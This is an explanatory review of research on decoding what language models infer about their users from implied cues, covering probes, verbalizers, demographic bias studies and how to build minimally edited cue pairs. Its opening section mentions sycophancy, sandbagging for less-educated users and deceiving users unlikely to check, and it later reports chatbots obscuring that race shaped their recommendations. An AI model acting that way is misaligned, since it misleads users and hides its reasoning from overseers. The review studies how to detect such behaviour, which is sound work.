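# Implied user attributes as test cases for decoding a language model's picture of its user

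## What is a language model's picture of its user, and when is an attribute implied?

Language models adapt their replies to the person they appear to be talking to, often when that person has disclosed nothing about themselves. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, give the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, without naming a home country. The model answers with the rate for the euro. If the user mentions Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo instead, the model answers with the rate for the yen.

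Something inside the model has to carry the difference from the first message to the reply. Researchers call it the *user model*, meaning the information in a language model's internal state about who the user is, as far as it shapes the replies. The user model is part of what the language model computes, not a second program. The landmark is a *cue*, meaning a word, topic or manner of writing that suggests something about the user without stating it. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) lists some cues that appear in ordinary chat, such as a mention of Kwanzaa (an African American holiday), the youth slang "no cap" and a question about playground games. A *cue pair* is two conversations that are identical except for a cue pointing to different values of one attribute, like the Paris and Tokyo versions above.

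The Eiffel Tower example may not show that the model inferred where the user lives. A tourist from Ohio planning a week in Paris would also want the euro rate, so the answer could come from the topic of the conversation. Choi and colleagues add that the model answers "what is the capital" with "Paris", but the topic would explain that too. A better follow-up is one they suggest for nationality in the same work, "where can I renew my driver's license?" Tourists rarely need to know this, so a reply that sends the user to a renewal centre in Tokyo is stronger evidence, though not proof, that the model inferred something about the person.

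The simplest use for a readout of the user model is to show it to the user. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a chat window with a side panel that displays the chatbot's current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user correct it. Developers also want to detect when a model treats users differently because of this estimate. Chen and colleagues mention sycophancy, where a system tells users what they probably want to hear given their apparent politics or demographics, and sandbagging, where it gives worse answers to users who seem less educated. Choi and colleagues add bias from demographic guesses and deception, where a model that tracks what a user knows might give a wrong answer to someone unlikely to check it.

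Chen and colleagues object to simply asking the model what it has assumed, because language models give unreliable accounts of how they reached an answer, and their explanations are often convincing but spurious. Reading the reasoning that newer models write before they answer doesn't solve this either. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the identities of 280 different users through an e-mail address and a memory file. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, the model's confidence that it would do what it had just said was 5.0 percentage points lower than with an ordinary member of the public. Yet a judge model found an explicit mention of who the user was in only 118 of 14,066 trials, though for these models it had only summaries of the reasoning to work from. Zhong and colleagues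 gave the model the identity rather than hinting at it, so the attribute wasn't implied, but the result does show how little of the effect appears in the written reasoning.

### Activations, probes and verbalizers

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of processing steps called *layers*. Each layer updates every token's list, drawing on the lists of the tokens before it, and the final layer's output determines which word comes next. Researchers call the intermediate numbers *activations*. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, the open model that Chen and colleagues studied, each token has 5,120 of them at each layer. Because later tokens draw on earlier ones, the activations at the end of a conversation can carry traces of a landmark mentioned many messages earlier, which is why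 Yan and colleagues read them at the last token. The model whose activations a researcher reads is called the *subject model*.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a user attribute from the model's activations at a layer and token position the researcher picks. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the products, and converts the sum into a probability that the user has a certain attribute value. In symbols, $p_\theta(x) = \sigma(\langle x, \theta \rangle)$, where $x$ is the list of activations, $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1. The weights are learned from labelled conversations without changing the subject model, and the probe can predict only the attribute it was trained on. Chen and colleagues train a separate probe for each value, such as one that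 separates adolescents from children, adults and older adults. To read an attribute, they also append an unfinished sentence to the conversation ("I think the age of this user is") and take the activations at its last token, where the model is about to produce a word for an age.

A *verbalizer* is a language model that takes in activations from the subject model at positions where it would normally take in tokens, and outputs text. Choi and colleagues give theirs a row of question marks followed by a question in plain English, such as what the subject model has inferred about the user's nationality. They replace the verbalizer's own activations at the question marks with activations copied from the subject model, and the verbalizer answers the question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026)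 give their verbalizer the activations of a single token inside a fixed prompt, without a question. It writes a description of those activations, which may not mention the user. Both teams start the verbalizer as a copy of the subject model and train it from there, so it begins with what the subject model learned about the sort of person who mentions Kwanzaa or the Eiffel Tower. A linear probe has only what it learns from its labelled examples.

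### Stated, implied and absent attributes

A user who writes "I am 16" *states* their age. A user who complains that a maths teacher confiscated their phone *implies* it, because the conversation suggests the attribute through cues without stating it. In a request to convert 40 miles to kilometres, age is *absent*, but the miles are a weak cue to nationality. Because one attribute can be absent from a message that implies another, the distinction applies to each attribute separately. Yan and colleagues make this distinction in their test set, which has a version of each scenario with cues, a neutral version and a version that explicitly names the demographic group.

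Some cases are borderline. Choi and colleagues generate descriptions that reveal a user attribute "directly or indirectly", and one of their examples for "female" describes the user as a mother of two children. The word "female" doesn't appear, but a mother is female by definition, so it is better to count the attribute as stated. Another item labeled "female" describes a user who often feels anxious while shopping for clothes in person and wants advice. Plenty of men could have written that message. Here the attribute is properly called implied, because the cue is linked to it by a tendency, or merely a stereotype, and the writer may be an exception.

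Stating a user's attribute is easier than writing a hint at it, but the two don't always have the same effect on a model. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six common ways of conveying a user's sociodemographic attributes, including explicit mentions and user names, across seven language models and four writing and advice tasks. The different cues gave highly correlated results overall, but the responses varied enough to change findings about bias. Weeber and colleagues warn in particular against relying on a single, overly explicit cue of a kind that real users seldom give.

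A subject model may assume a value for a user attribute even when the conversation doesn't imply one. Chen and colleagues' dashboard opens every conversation with all attributes at "unknown", which is sensible when there is no evidence yet. But Choi and colleagues report that their subject model assumes the United States by default when they test for country. If a decoder reads "American" from a conversation with no hint of nationality, it may be right about the subject model's default but wrong about the user.

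### Three quantities a readout can match

A "correct" reading can therefore mean agreement with any of three things:

- The *true attribute* is what a real user actually is, as that user reports it. Choi and colleagues take it from PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose participants also filled in a survey about themselves.
- The *intended label* is the value that the writer of a test conversation meant the cue to suggest. The writer is often another language model, prompted to produce a stereotypical first-person description of, say, a Korean or an archaeologist.
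- The *revealed belief* is the value the subject model acts on, which researchers estimate from its replies to follow-up requests. "Belief" is shorthand for this pattern in the replies and makes no claim about a mental life behind it.

All three can differ. In one of Choi and colleagues' test messages, the user can't start the day without a bowl of kimchi jjigae, a Korean stew, and the intended label is evidently South Korea. Suppose a Canadian who picked up the habit from a flatmate sends this message and then asks where to renew a driver's license. Suppose also that the subject model falls back on its default and gives directions to an American motor vehicle office. The true attribute is Canada, the intended label is South Korea and the revealed belief is the United States. A probe that outputs "South Korea" would be marked correct on a test that uses intended labels, but it would be wrong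 about both the person and the model.

Existing test sets rarely supply all three quantities for the same conversation. Synthetic messages have no true attribute because no real user wrote them. PRISM chats come from real users, but nobody planted a cue in them, so they have no intended label. For example, one PRISM user asks how to earn extra money to pay down credit card debt, and then how to stop overspending. The user's survey answer for gender is "male", but it is hard to identify anything in the conversation that implies this.

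The revealed belief is what matters for understanding a model's behaviour. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, argue that a model's belief about its user has no external ground truth, and that the goal is to recover who the model takes the user to be. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an incident that shows why this matters, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a prompt written entirely in English. Their verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. They eventually found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language. A decoder that reported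 "English speaker" from those activations would have matched the visible text but missed the reason for the Russian reply. Even the dashboard needs the revealed belief, because users already know the truth about themselves and want to see where the model is wrong.

### Why an implied attribute is the harder test

When a user writes "I am 16", the activations computed from that text are likely to carry the number whether or not the model uses it, so a decoder can score well by copying it. In Choi and colleagues' training data, a system prompt (background instructions placed before the conversation) describes the user. To keep the decoder from reading that description directly, they took activations only from the user's question that follows. An implied attribute is not stated in the text, so the model or the decoder has to infer it, for example by getting from the Eiffel Tower to France.

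Holmov and colleagues tested how well probes trained on stated attributes transfer to natural conversations. They trained the probes on prompts that open with an explicit cue about the user. On more prompts of this kind, the probes reached macro-F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 on three subject models (macro-F1 is classification quality averaged over the possible values, with 1 as perfect). On natural conversations, the same probes scored 0.39 to 0.43. Some of the drop probably comes from a change of target, because the correct answer there was the subject model's own multiple-choice guess about the user rather than a planted fact. Even so, a near-perfect score on stated attributes is clearly weak evidence that a probe can decode implied ones.

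Even when a user doesn't state an attribute, the wording of the message can still hint at it. In a talk on this line of research, Viegas (2024) used the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", for which a probe for socioeconomic status predicts a wealthy user, and asked whether the probe captures attributes of users or only of the words they use. "Rolls-Royce" goes with wealth in most text, so a classifier with no access to the model's activations could learn the association from the word alone. A user who writes "I polish my boss's Rolls-Royce" is probably not rich. If the probe still predicts "wealthy", it has detected the mention of the car rather than the user's wealth.

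*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) makes the general point that a probe score may reflect only what the input already gives away, so it means little until one knows how well simple features of the input do. For implied attributes, the relevant comparison is the *text floor*, the accuracy that a simple classifier reaches from the words of the conversation without the subject model. This comparison is needed because the subject model computes its activations from the text, so the activations can't contain more information about the true attribute or the intended label than the text does (this is the data-processing inequality, which Garg also invokes). An ideal reader of the text would do at least as well on either target as an ideal reader of the activations. High accuracy on those targets is therefore possible even if the subject model never formed any view of its user. A verbalizer adds the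 risk of an *echo*, where the verbalizer uses its own general knowledge to infer Korea from kimchi although the subject model did not draw that inference.

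## Which cues lead a model to infer age, gender, nationality or expertise?

Researchers inferred personal attributes from casual conversation before chatbots were common, and their examples still cover most of the relevant cues. *Listening between the Lines* (Tigunova, Yates and colleagues, 2019) describes a user who asks where to have "brekky" and then wants something to do with the kids, who have already been to the zoo. "Brekky" suggests an Australian, though British people also use the word, and the kids and the zoo suggest a parent. A user who writes "product code in Redmond" is probably a software engineer at Microsoft, which has its headquarters there.

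The main kinds of cue for the four attributes are:

| Attribute | Topics and circumstances | Names and manner of writing |
|---|---|---|
| Age | school, retirement, playground games, trips to the mall | slang such as "no cap" |
| Gender | hobbies, food and drink, care work, technical work | first name |
| Nationality | dishes, holidays, landmarks, local institutions such as a motor vehicle office | first name, dialect, spelling, miles or kilometres |
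| Expertise | job tasks, tools, the kind of problem | technical vocabulary, how specific the question is, typing behaviour |

Ordinary writing contains plenty of these cues. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple classifiers on more than a million Reddit comments and compared them with a rule that always guesses the most common group. The classifiers' macro-F1 was higher by about 0.25 for whether the writer was female, 0.25 for being from the United States and 0.24 for being under 25. These figures probably overstate how much people reveal by implication, because some commenters stated the attribute outright and the researchers had selected the most promising forums. The figures also don't show that a chatbot acts on the cues.

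### Gender

Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 language models 212 everyday questions with no names, pronouns or other explicit signs of who was asking. They told each model to work out the asker's gender, race, income and education, and whether the asker lived in a city or the countryside. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed for nearly every question, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most of the models that guessed a gender chose "male" far more often than "female".

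The topic of the question still affected the guesses. Guesses of "female" were concentrated in questions about nursing, teaching, caregiving, wellness and household or travel planning. Questions about software, cybersecurity, data science and finance mostly led to guesses of "male". One guess about the person asking "What should I know before going on a cruise?" was that she was a woman, and the reason given was that she was planning ahead.

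The main prompt offered two options for each attribute and no "Unknown", so these rates partly measure how readily a model guesses when asked to. When Panda and colleagues told the models to avoid stereotypes and answer "Unknown" if there were no clear clues, the models almost stopped guessing gender and race.

Panda and colleagues also tested whether the guess matters for the reply. They had three models answer each question once with no mention of gender, once for a male user and once for a female user. They then converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distances between the lists. For the 157 questions where GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed a man, its reply with no gender mentioned was at a mean distance of 0.93 from the reply for a man and 0.96 from the reply for a woman. For the 53 questions where it had guessed a woman, that reply was closer to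 the one for a woman, at 0.95 against 0.97. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B showed differences of 0.01 to 0.02 in the same direction.

Panda and colleagues interpret this as silent personalization, but the topic could also explain it. A plain answer about caregiving may resemble the answer for a woman because caregiving and stereotypes of women share vocabulary, even if the model has inferred nothing about the user.

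*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) controlled the cues more tightly. It filled templates with items that research articles or an existing bias test link to a group, such as beer for men and miso soup for Asian users. Each simulated user opened with a greeting, then discussed these items for six rounds with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B. When the user had disclosed nothing and asked directly ("What is my race?"), no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers for any attribute.

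Indirect questions, such as a request for books that represent "people from my background", did show significant effects for some groups and models. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian items, Llama's story about the user's own culture included Korean street food and K-pop.

The clearest behavioural effect for gender appeared when the user first stated a gender and then discussed interests stereotypical of another. Gemma then mentioned the stereotyped gender in an additional 7.8% to 26.3% of its answers to indirect questions, depending on the combination. The other two models showed no consistent increase, although linear probes on their activations did detect gender stereotypes.

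### When is an inference from a cue proportionate?

Some inference from a cue is reasonable. Suppose that half of all users are women and that women mention a certain hobby 1.5 times as often as men. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the cue are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two frequencies:

$$\frac{P(\text{woman}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{man}\mid\text{cue})}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times 1.5=1.5$$

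Odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%. A model that acts as if the probability were 95% exaggerates a real tendency. A probability of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the hobby would have to be 19 times as common among women as among men to justify it.

Several weak cues can together provide strong evidence. If each of the six rounds in Neplenbroek and colleagues' conversations contained an independent cue with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, even odds would rise to $1.5^6 \approx 11.4$ to 1, a probability of about 92%. Real cues overlap, since people who sew often also knit, so the justified probability would be lower. Still, a confident guess is less clearly an exaggeration after six rounds of stereotyped topics than after one.

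The inference also depends on the overall share of users who are women. If that share were only 30%, the same single cue would raise the probability that a user is a woman to 39%, and "male" would still be the better guess. The male default in DAIQ could therefore reflect an estimate of who uses chatbots, although this wouldn't justify treating an individual user as certainly male.

A forced choice like the one in DAIQ can't detect whether a model exaggerates the link between a cue and a group, because a model that is 60% confident and one that is 95% confident both answer "female". Detecting exaggeration requires an estimate of the model's confidence and a figure for how common the cue is in each group. Official records provide that figure for first names. For foods and hobbies, researchers have mostly used lists of stereotypes, which don't show whether the tendency is real or how strong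 it is.

### Age

There is much less behavioural evidence on age. Panda and colleagues left it out of their audit. Neplenbroek and colleagues included four age groups, with cues such as going to the mall for teenagers, but their indirect follow-up questions measured age poorly. Even when users had stated their age and then discussed only neutral topics, Gemma's answers to these questions named the right age group about 38% of the time by the end of the conversation. About 56% of the answers named no age group.

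Answers often show no sign of a user's age even when the user states it, so the lack of any mention of an implied age is little evidence about whether the model inferred it. The scoring also relied on keywords, so a model that shortened its sentences for an apparent child without using a word like "child" would have counted as showing no effect.

Age cues also often leave unclear whose age they reflect. A question about playground games could come from a child, a parent or a teacher. Life circumstances are usually better cues to the user's age than interests are, since complaining about one's own homework rules out more people than liking malls does.

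### Nationality

*Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the largest behavioural study related to nationality, tests 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries. Each prompt gives a name in the form "My name is..." and asks for suggestions about food and drink, clothing or traditions. The main analysis covers Aya, DeepSeek, Llama 3 and Mistral Nemo, with a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini. Another language model labelled whether each reply leaned towards one culture, and its labels matched human labels on 91% of a sample of 300.

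Pawar and colleagues isolated the effect of a name by taking the share of replies that leaned towards the associated culture when the prompt contained the name and subtracting the share that did so without it. On average, a name raised the share of culturally slanted replies from 0.1% to 5% for clothing and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions. The associations were strongest for Japan, Korea, India and the United States, at 20% to 35%. For Switzerland, Canada and Sweden, a local name sometimes made replies less specific to the country than no name did.

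Many names are used in several countries, and the replies were split among them. For "Juan", 13.9% of replies leaned towards Mexico, 11.3% towards the United States, 6.2% towards Spain and 3.0% towards Peru. Pawar and colleagues interpret this as a flattening of identity, in which the model defaults to cultures with more text about them. The pattern could also partly reflect how many people have the name, since there are more people called Juan in Mexico than in Peru. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the replies with the number of people who have the name in each country.

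These results are about presumed culture, which is not the same as nationality. A Canadian named Kenji may welcome a Japanese recipe and still need Canadian tax advice. Even without a name, the models' suggestions leaned towards the United States, Türkiye, China and Italy, so an Italian suggestion does not necessarily mean the model inferred that the user is Italian. Choi and colleagues' driver's license question is a better test of nationality.

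Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, studied recommendations of real places, which makes the effect easier to measure. They sent requests for universities and neighbourhoods to seven chatbots, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, with 8,600 requests per chatbot for each task. Some requests stated the user's race. Others only implied it, by mentioning an activity or organization linked to a racial group or by using features of a dialect. The outcome was the average share of that group, $g$, among the people in the recommended places, $R$:

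$$\text{Mean share}(R,g)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{\text{people of group } g \text{ in } r}{\text{all people in } r}$$

If a chatbot recommends three neighbourhoods to Black users, and 10%, 20% and 60% of the residents are Black, the mean Black share is 30%. Kantharuban and colleagues found that stating the user's race shifted this mean most. Mentioning activities and organizations linked to a race shifted it less but consistently, while dialect had a small effect that only sometimes reached statistical significance. When asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the chatbots gave answers that obscured the effect.

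The study covers four racial groups within the United States, so it bears on nationality only by analogy. It also has the same problem as the Eiffel Tower example. In one case, a student mentions volunteering with an organization that mainly serves Black communities, and the chatbot recommends historically Black universities. A white student with the same volunteering record might welcome those suggestions too.

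### Does the reply follow the inferred group or the wording?

A cue can change a model's reply without leading the model to infer anything about the user. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this on requests for medical, legal and salary advice, using GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They signalled race through a first name, African American Vernacular English, a real user's earlier conversation or an explicit label. Separately, they asked each model to classify the user as Black, White or unknown from the same prompts.

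Explicit labels led Llama and GPT-5.2 to answer "Black" in more than 99% of the relevant cases, and OLMo in 65.1%. The implicit cues did far less:

- Dialect led to "Black" in 14.5% of cases for Llama and 9.7% for GPT-5.2.
- First names led to it in 4.7% to 11.2% of cases for Llama and 8.6% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2, depending on the list of names.
- Earlier conversations led to it in less than 2% of cases for every model.

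OLMo answered "White" for nearly all of the implicit cues, so a test that counts each of these prompts as coming from a Black user would usually be wrong about what the models inferred.

Tonneau and colleagues then compared versions of the same underlying question to check whether the advice varied more with the race the model had inferred or with the intended label. The inferred race had a statistically significant effect in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and in those seven its effect was larger than that of the intended label. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, for example, the inferred race was associated with a difference of $1,239 and the intended label with a difference of $238, which was not statistically significant. The two exceptions were GPT-5.2's medical and legal advice.

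This is some of the best behavioural evidence that models act on an inference about the user rather than only on the cue. It is still indirect, because the classification came from a separate prompt. Tonneau and colleagues caution that such answers may reflect how the task is framed rather than a stable internal representation.

OLMo never classified a user as Black on the basis of dialect, yet its advice changed more with dialect than either other model's did. The wording itself seems to have changed the advice. A decoder that reported "Black user" from OLMo's activations on these prompts might match the intended label and predict that the advice would change, but it would misidentify the cause.

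Gender results also depend on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations, two ways of signalling gender led to opposite conclusions about which gender got the higher salary figure or the more frequent "yes". Tonneau and colleagues calculate that an audit with a single cue would get the direction of the gender difference wrong in 22.6% of cases, if the direction given by most cues is treated as correct.

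### Expertise

There is little direct evidence on whether chatbots infer expertise from hints and change their answers accordingly. Most tests state the reader's level instead. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) follows a line of evaluations that use prompts such as "explain like I am a 5th grader". *ELI-Why* (2025) likewise has models write explanations for readers with an elementary, high school or graduate education. These tests show whether a model can adjust an explanation on request, but not whether it can notice that an adjustment is needed.

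*ExPerT* (2026) uses the wording of a query and the user's typing behaviour to estimate their expertise on a four-step scale from novice to expert. The system makes this estimate in a separate step, then passes it to the model that writes the answer. The paper therefore shows that queries and keystrokes can serve as cues to expertise, but it does not establish whether an ordinary chatbot uses them unprompted.

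Two results on related attributes suggest that models might infer expertise. In DAIQ, most models guessed the asker's education more readily than gender or race, and they nearly always guessed that it was high. Qwen2.5-72B did so for over 95% of questions while seldom guessing gender or race. In Tonneau and colleagues' experiment, the prompt's reading level, a score based on word and sentence length, predicted the advice in all nine combinations of model and task. However, the reading level varied mainly because the researchers switched between cues such as dialect and earlier conversations, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of those cues. General education is also a poor proxy for expertise in a subject, since a surgeon may know nothing about computer networks.

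Expertise is especially hard to separate from topic, because a technical question calls for a technical answer whoever asks it. A test could separate them by having the user first mention a specialist problem, such as a routing fault between two networks, and then ask something basic like "how does Wi-Fi work?" If the answer skips the basics, the model has probably inferred something about the user.

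### How the four attributes differ as targets

A correct reading is more impressive when the attribute has more possible values. Studies of gender usually offer two values, so a random guess is right half the time. With the 30 countries in Pawar and colleagues' study, a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. Neplenbroek and colleagues included non-binary users as a third gender but found no stereotyped items for them, so their data has no cues for that value.

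Age and expertise are ordered, so some errors are worse than others, but plain accuracy counts them all equally. Mistaking a novice for an expert, for example, is worse than mistaking a novice for an intermediate user. Age also needs cut-off points, and researchers choose different ones. A 21-year-old is a teenager in Tigunova and colleagues' scheme, where the teenage band runs from 14 to 23, but an adult in Neplenbroek and colleagues' scheme, where adulthood starts at 20. Expertise also varies by subject, so one user can be an expert and a novice within the same conversation.

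Defaults make some values much harder to test than others. If a model treats users as American without any cue, classifying a user as American after a mention of Thanksgiving doesn't show that the cue had any effect. In Kantharuban and colleagues' results, white users got nearly the same recommendations whether or not they disclosed their race, because the baseline recommendations already matched those for white users. Cues that point away from the default are therefore more informative. Defaults also differ between models. In Tonneau and colleagues' experiment, Llama and OLMo classified nearly all users without a cue as White, whereas GPT-5.2 mostly answered "Unknown", even though the prompt asked for a best guess on weak signals.

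Models name some attributes less readily than others. When Panda and colleagues told models to answer "Unknown" without clear clues, guesses about gender and race almost vanished, but guesses of a high education persisted in several models. A direct question may therefore reveal an assumption about education but miss one about gender. For gender and race in particular, a refusal is poor evidence that the model has made no assumption, because Neplenbroek and colleagues' models responded so differently to direct and indirect questions.

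## How are conversations that differ only in a cue built?

A cue pair changes only the few words that carry the cue. This avoids a problem with many experiments on cues, which change several things at once. Tonneau and colleagues' prompts, for example, varied both the kind of cue and the reading level.

Researchers in language processing made minimally edited pairs of texts before anyone used them to study a chatbot's picture of its user. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to revise labelled documents, such as positive and negative film reviews, so that a different label applied. The revisions had to be coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, stated the rule against unnecessary changes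 more strictly, banning any edit that wasn't needed to flip the label.

The ban matters because classifiers pick up accidental patterns. If most horror films in a collection have bad reviews, a classifier may learn to treat the word "horror" as negative. Once every review of a horror film is paired with a revised version that gives the opposite verdict, the genre no longer predicts the label. In the 2020 experiments, classifiers trained on both the originals and the revisions were less sensitive to features like genre than classifiers trained on only one of the two sets.

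Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used small edits of this kind for testing rather than training. It makes sense to count a pair as correct only if the decoder gets both versions right. A decoder that outputs "novice" for every conversation gets half the conversations right but none of the pairs, and one that guesses randomly between two values gets a quarter of the pairs.

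In these precedents, the edit determines the correct label. A film review rewritten as praise is positive. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs like "The parents are" and "The parent is", where English grammar determines the right verb. With cue pairs, no such rule determines what a language model will infer about a user who writes "access point" instead of "wifi box". Editing the cue changes the intended label, but it may not change what the subject model infers.

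### A worked pair: failing home wifi

Suppose a researcher tests whether a decoder can read a user's expertise in home networking by having a language model write a request for help once as a technician and once as a layman. The model might produce "AP drops 5 GHz clients nightly, suggestions?" and "Hi, sorry to bother you, but my internet goes off every evening and my grandson normally fixes it. Could you please help?" These messages differ in expertise, but also in politeness, length, the user's apparent age and how much they reveal about the fault. A decoder could tell them apart by any of these.

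Building a proper pair takes more steps:

1. Pick one attribute and two values, in this case "expert" and "novice".
2. Write one carrier conversation, which is the text that both versions share. People with either value should plausibly send it, so a question about configuring a corporate firewall wouldn't do.
3. Change only the span that holds the cue. It helps to place this span before the final question, so that both versions end in the same words and the researcher can read the activations there.
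4. Match length, tone and request. Both users should report the same facts and want the same thing.
5. Remove anything that states the attribute or nearly does. "At work I look after the routers" is too close to a statement of expertise, just as "mother of two" is a statement of gender.
6. Add a version without the cue, to find out what the decoder outputs by default.
7. Add a version that states the attribute, for each value. If the decoder can't read expertise even from "I'm a network engineer", its failure on an implied version is little evidence about implied attributes in particular.
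8. Repeat the process with several unrelated cues for each value.

For the wifi problem, the carrier could be: "Our home wifi has failed every evening this week. [...], then works again about a minute later. What should I try first?" The versions fill the gap as follows:

| Version | Text in the gap | Sentence added at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Technician's vocabulary | The access point drops all the 5 GHz clients | none |
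| Layman's vocabulary | The wifi box drops everything on the faster network | none |
| No cue | The router drops everything on the 5 GHz network | none |
| Expertise stated | same as "No cue" | I'm a network engineer. |
| Lack of expertise stated | same as "No cue" | I know nothing about networks. |

The verb "drops" works in both versions because it doesn't imply that the router itself ended the connections. A technician might well write that the access point "deauthenticates" its clients (the devices connected to it), but that would narrow down the possible causes, so a different reply would be appropriate whoever was asking.

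The version without a cue in the table still mentions the faster network, but in terms that appear on the packaging of many routers. Deleting the whole clause would have removed that detail too. No message about a wifi fault is completely neutral about expertise, though, because experts are less likely to need help with one.

Politeness is the same in both main versions, because neither user says hello or thank you. But several other things still changed by accident:

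- Apparent age and gender: "wifi box" may suggest a child or an older person, and technical vocabulary may suggest a man, as technical topics did in DAIQ.
- Apparent fluency: a network engineer who learned English late might not know the term "access point".
- Length in tokens: each filler has nine words, but the subject model may split them into different numbers of tokens, which shifts the position of everything that follows.
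- Precision: "5 GHz" names a frequency band exactly, whereas "the faster network" could be ambiguous on a router with three bands.

Further edits to the same sentence can't remove all of these side effects, so the last step is to use unrelated cues. For example, the expert's message could open with "I spent today installing servers at a client's office", and the novice's could replace "servers" with "carpets". The rest of the message, including the description of the fault, stays the same. This cue also implies a different occupation and probably a different income, but it doesn't make either user seem less fluent.

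Both cues still suggest that the expert works in IT. A third cue could avoid this. The user might mention that their children gave them a birthday present, which is a managed switch (a configurable device for connecting computers, which few households own) in one version and a cast-iron pan in the other. The expert is now more likely to be a hobbyist, and both users are parents. If the decoder outputs "expert" for all three cues, expertise explains the results better than age, fluency or occupation does.

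### What a pair can and can't establish

Let $r(x)$ be the probability that a decoder assigns to "expert" when it reads the activations for message $x$. The pair gives the difference

$$\Delta = r(x_{\text{technician}}) - r(x_{\text{layman}})$$

If the decoder, its question and the part of the message it reads stay the same, only the edited span can cause a systematic difference between the decoder's answers. A decoder that samples its answers also produces random differences, which the researcher can average out by repeating the readout. If a technician and a layman had written the two conversations independently, differences in topic or length could also have changed the answers.

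However, we can know that the edited span caused the difference without knowing which property of the span did. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call every edit of this kind a compound treatment, because it bundles the variable of interest with incidental changes in wording. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. A harmless paraphrase of a single sentence changed the answer almost as often, in 14.1% of cases, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of sensitivity to gender.

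Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a control that paraphrases the original text and changes about the same share of its tokens as the targeted edit does. The share matters because larger rewordings change more of a model's answers. In a test of whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. With the matched control, only 5 of 120 tests from an earlier medical study remained statistically significant, and none of the five concerned gender. Repeating the same prompt to measure random variation was not an adequate substitute, because 12 of the 14 effects that exceeded this variation did not survive the comparison with paraphrases.

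Yang and colleagues tested only answers, but the same control would work for decoders. The wifi edit replaces 7 of the message's 30 words, or about 23%. A paraphrase of the technician's version could also replace seven words while keeping the technical terms. It could begin "The home wifi has stopped each night this week" and say that the access point works again "roughly one minute afterwards".

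Suppose the decoder's probability for "expert" is 0.80 for the technician's version, 0.35 for the layman's version and 0.74 for the paraphrase. Changing the vocabulary shifted the probability by 0.45, while paraphrasing shifted it by 0.06, so the decoder is responding to more than rewording alone. If the paraphrase had scored 0.40 instead, comparing the technician's and layman's versions would provide almost no evidence that expertise mattered.

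A paraphrase can also change too much. Yang and colleagues note that paraphrases written by a language model may shift the meaning, which makes the comparison overly strict. The problem is worse when the cue is a manner of writing. Replacing "clients" with "gadgets" would change the cue that was meant to stay fixed, so someone has to check each paraphrase.

Recording the decoder's probabilities, not just its top answer, is also useful. When Yang and colleagues changed the gender in short biographies from male to female, the log-odds that Qwen3-32B assigned to "professor" over "nurse" fell by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. The effect survived the paraphrase control but rarely changed which profession the model chose, so a test that counted only changed answers would have shown almost no bias.

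Even a large difference that survives the control doesn't show that the subject model inferred anything about the user's expertise. There are at least three ways the edited span could lead the decoder to output "expert":

- The subject model infers that the user is an expert, and the decoder reads this inference.
- The activations carry the words "access point", and the decoder itself associates these words with experts. This is an echo.
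- The subject model infers something related, such as a job in IT, and the decoder converts this into expertise.

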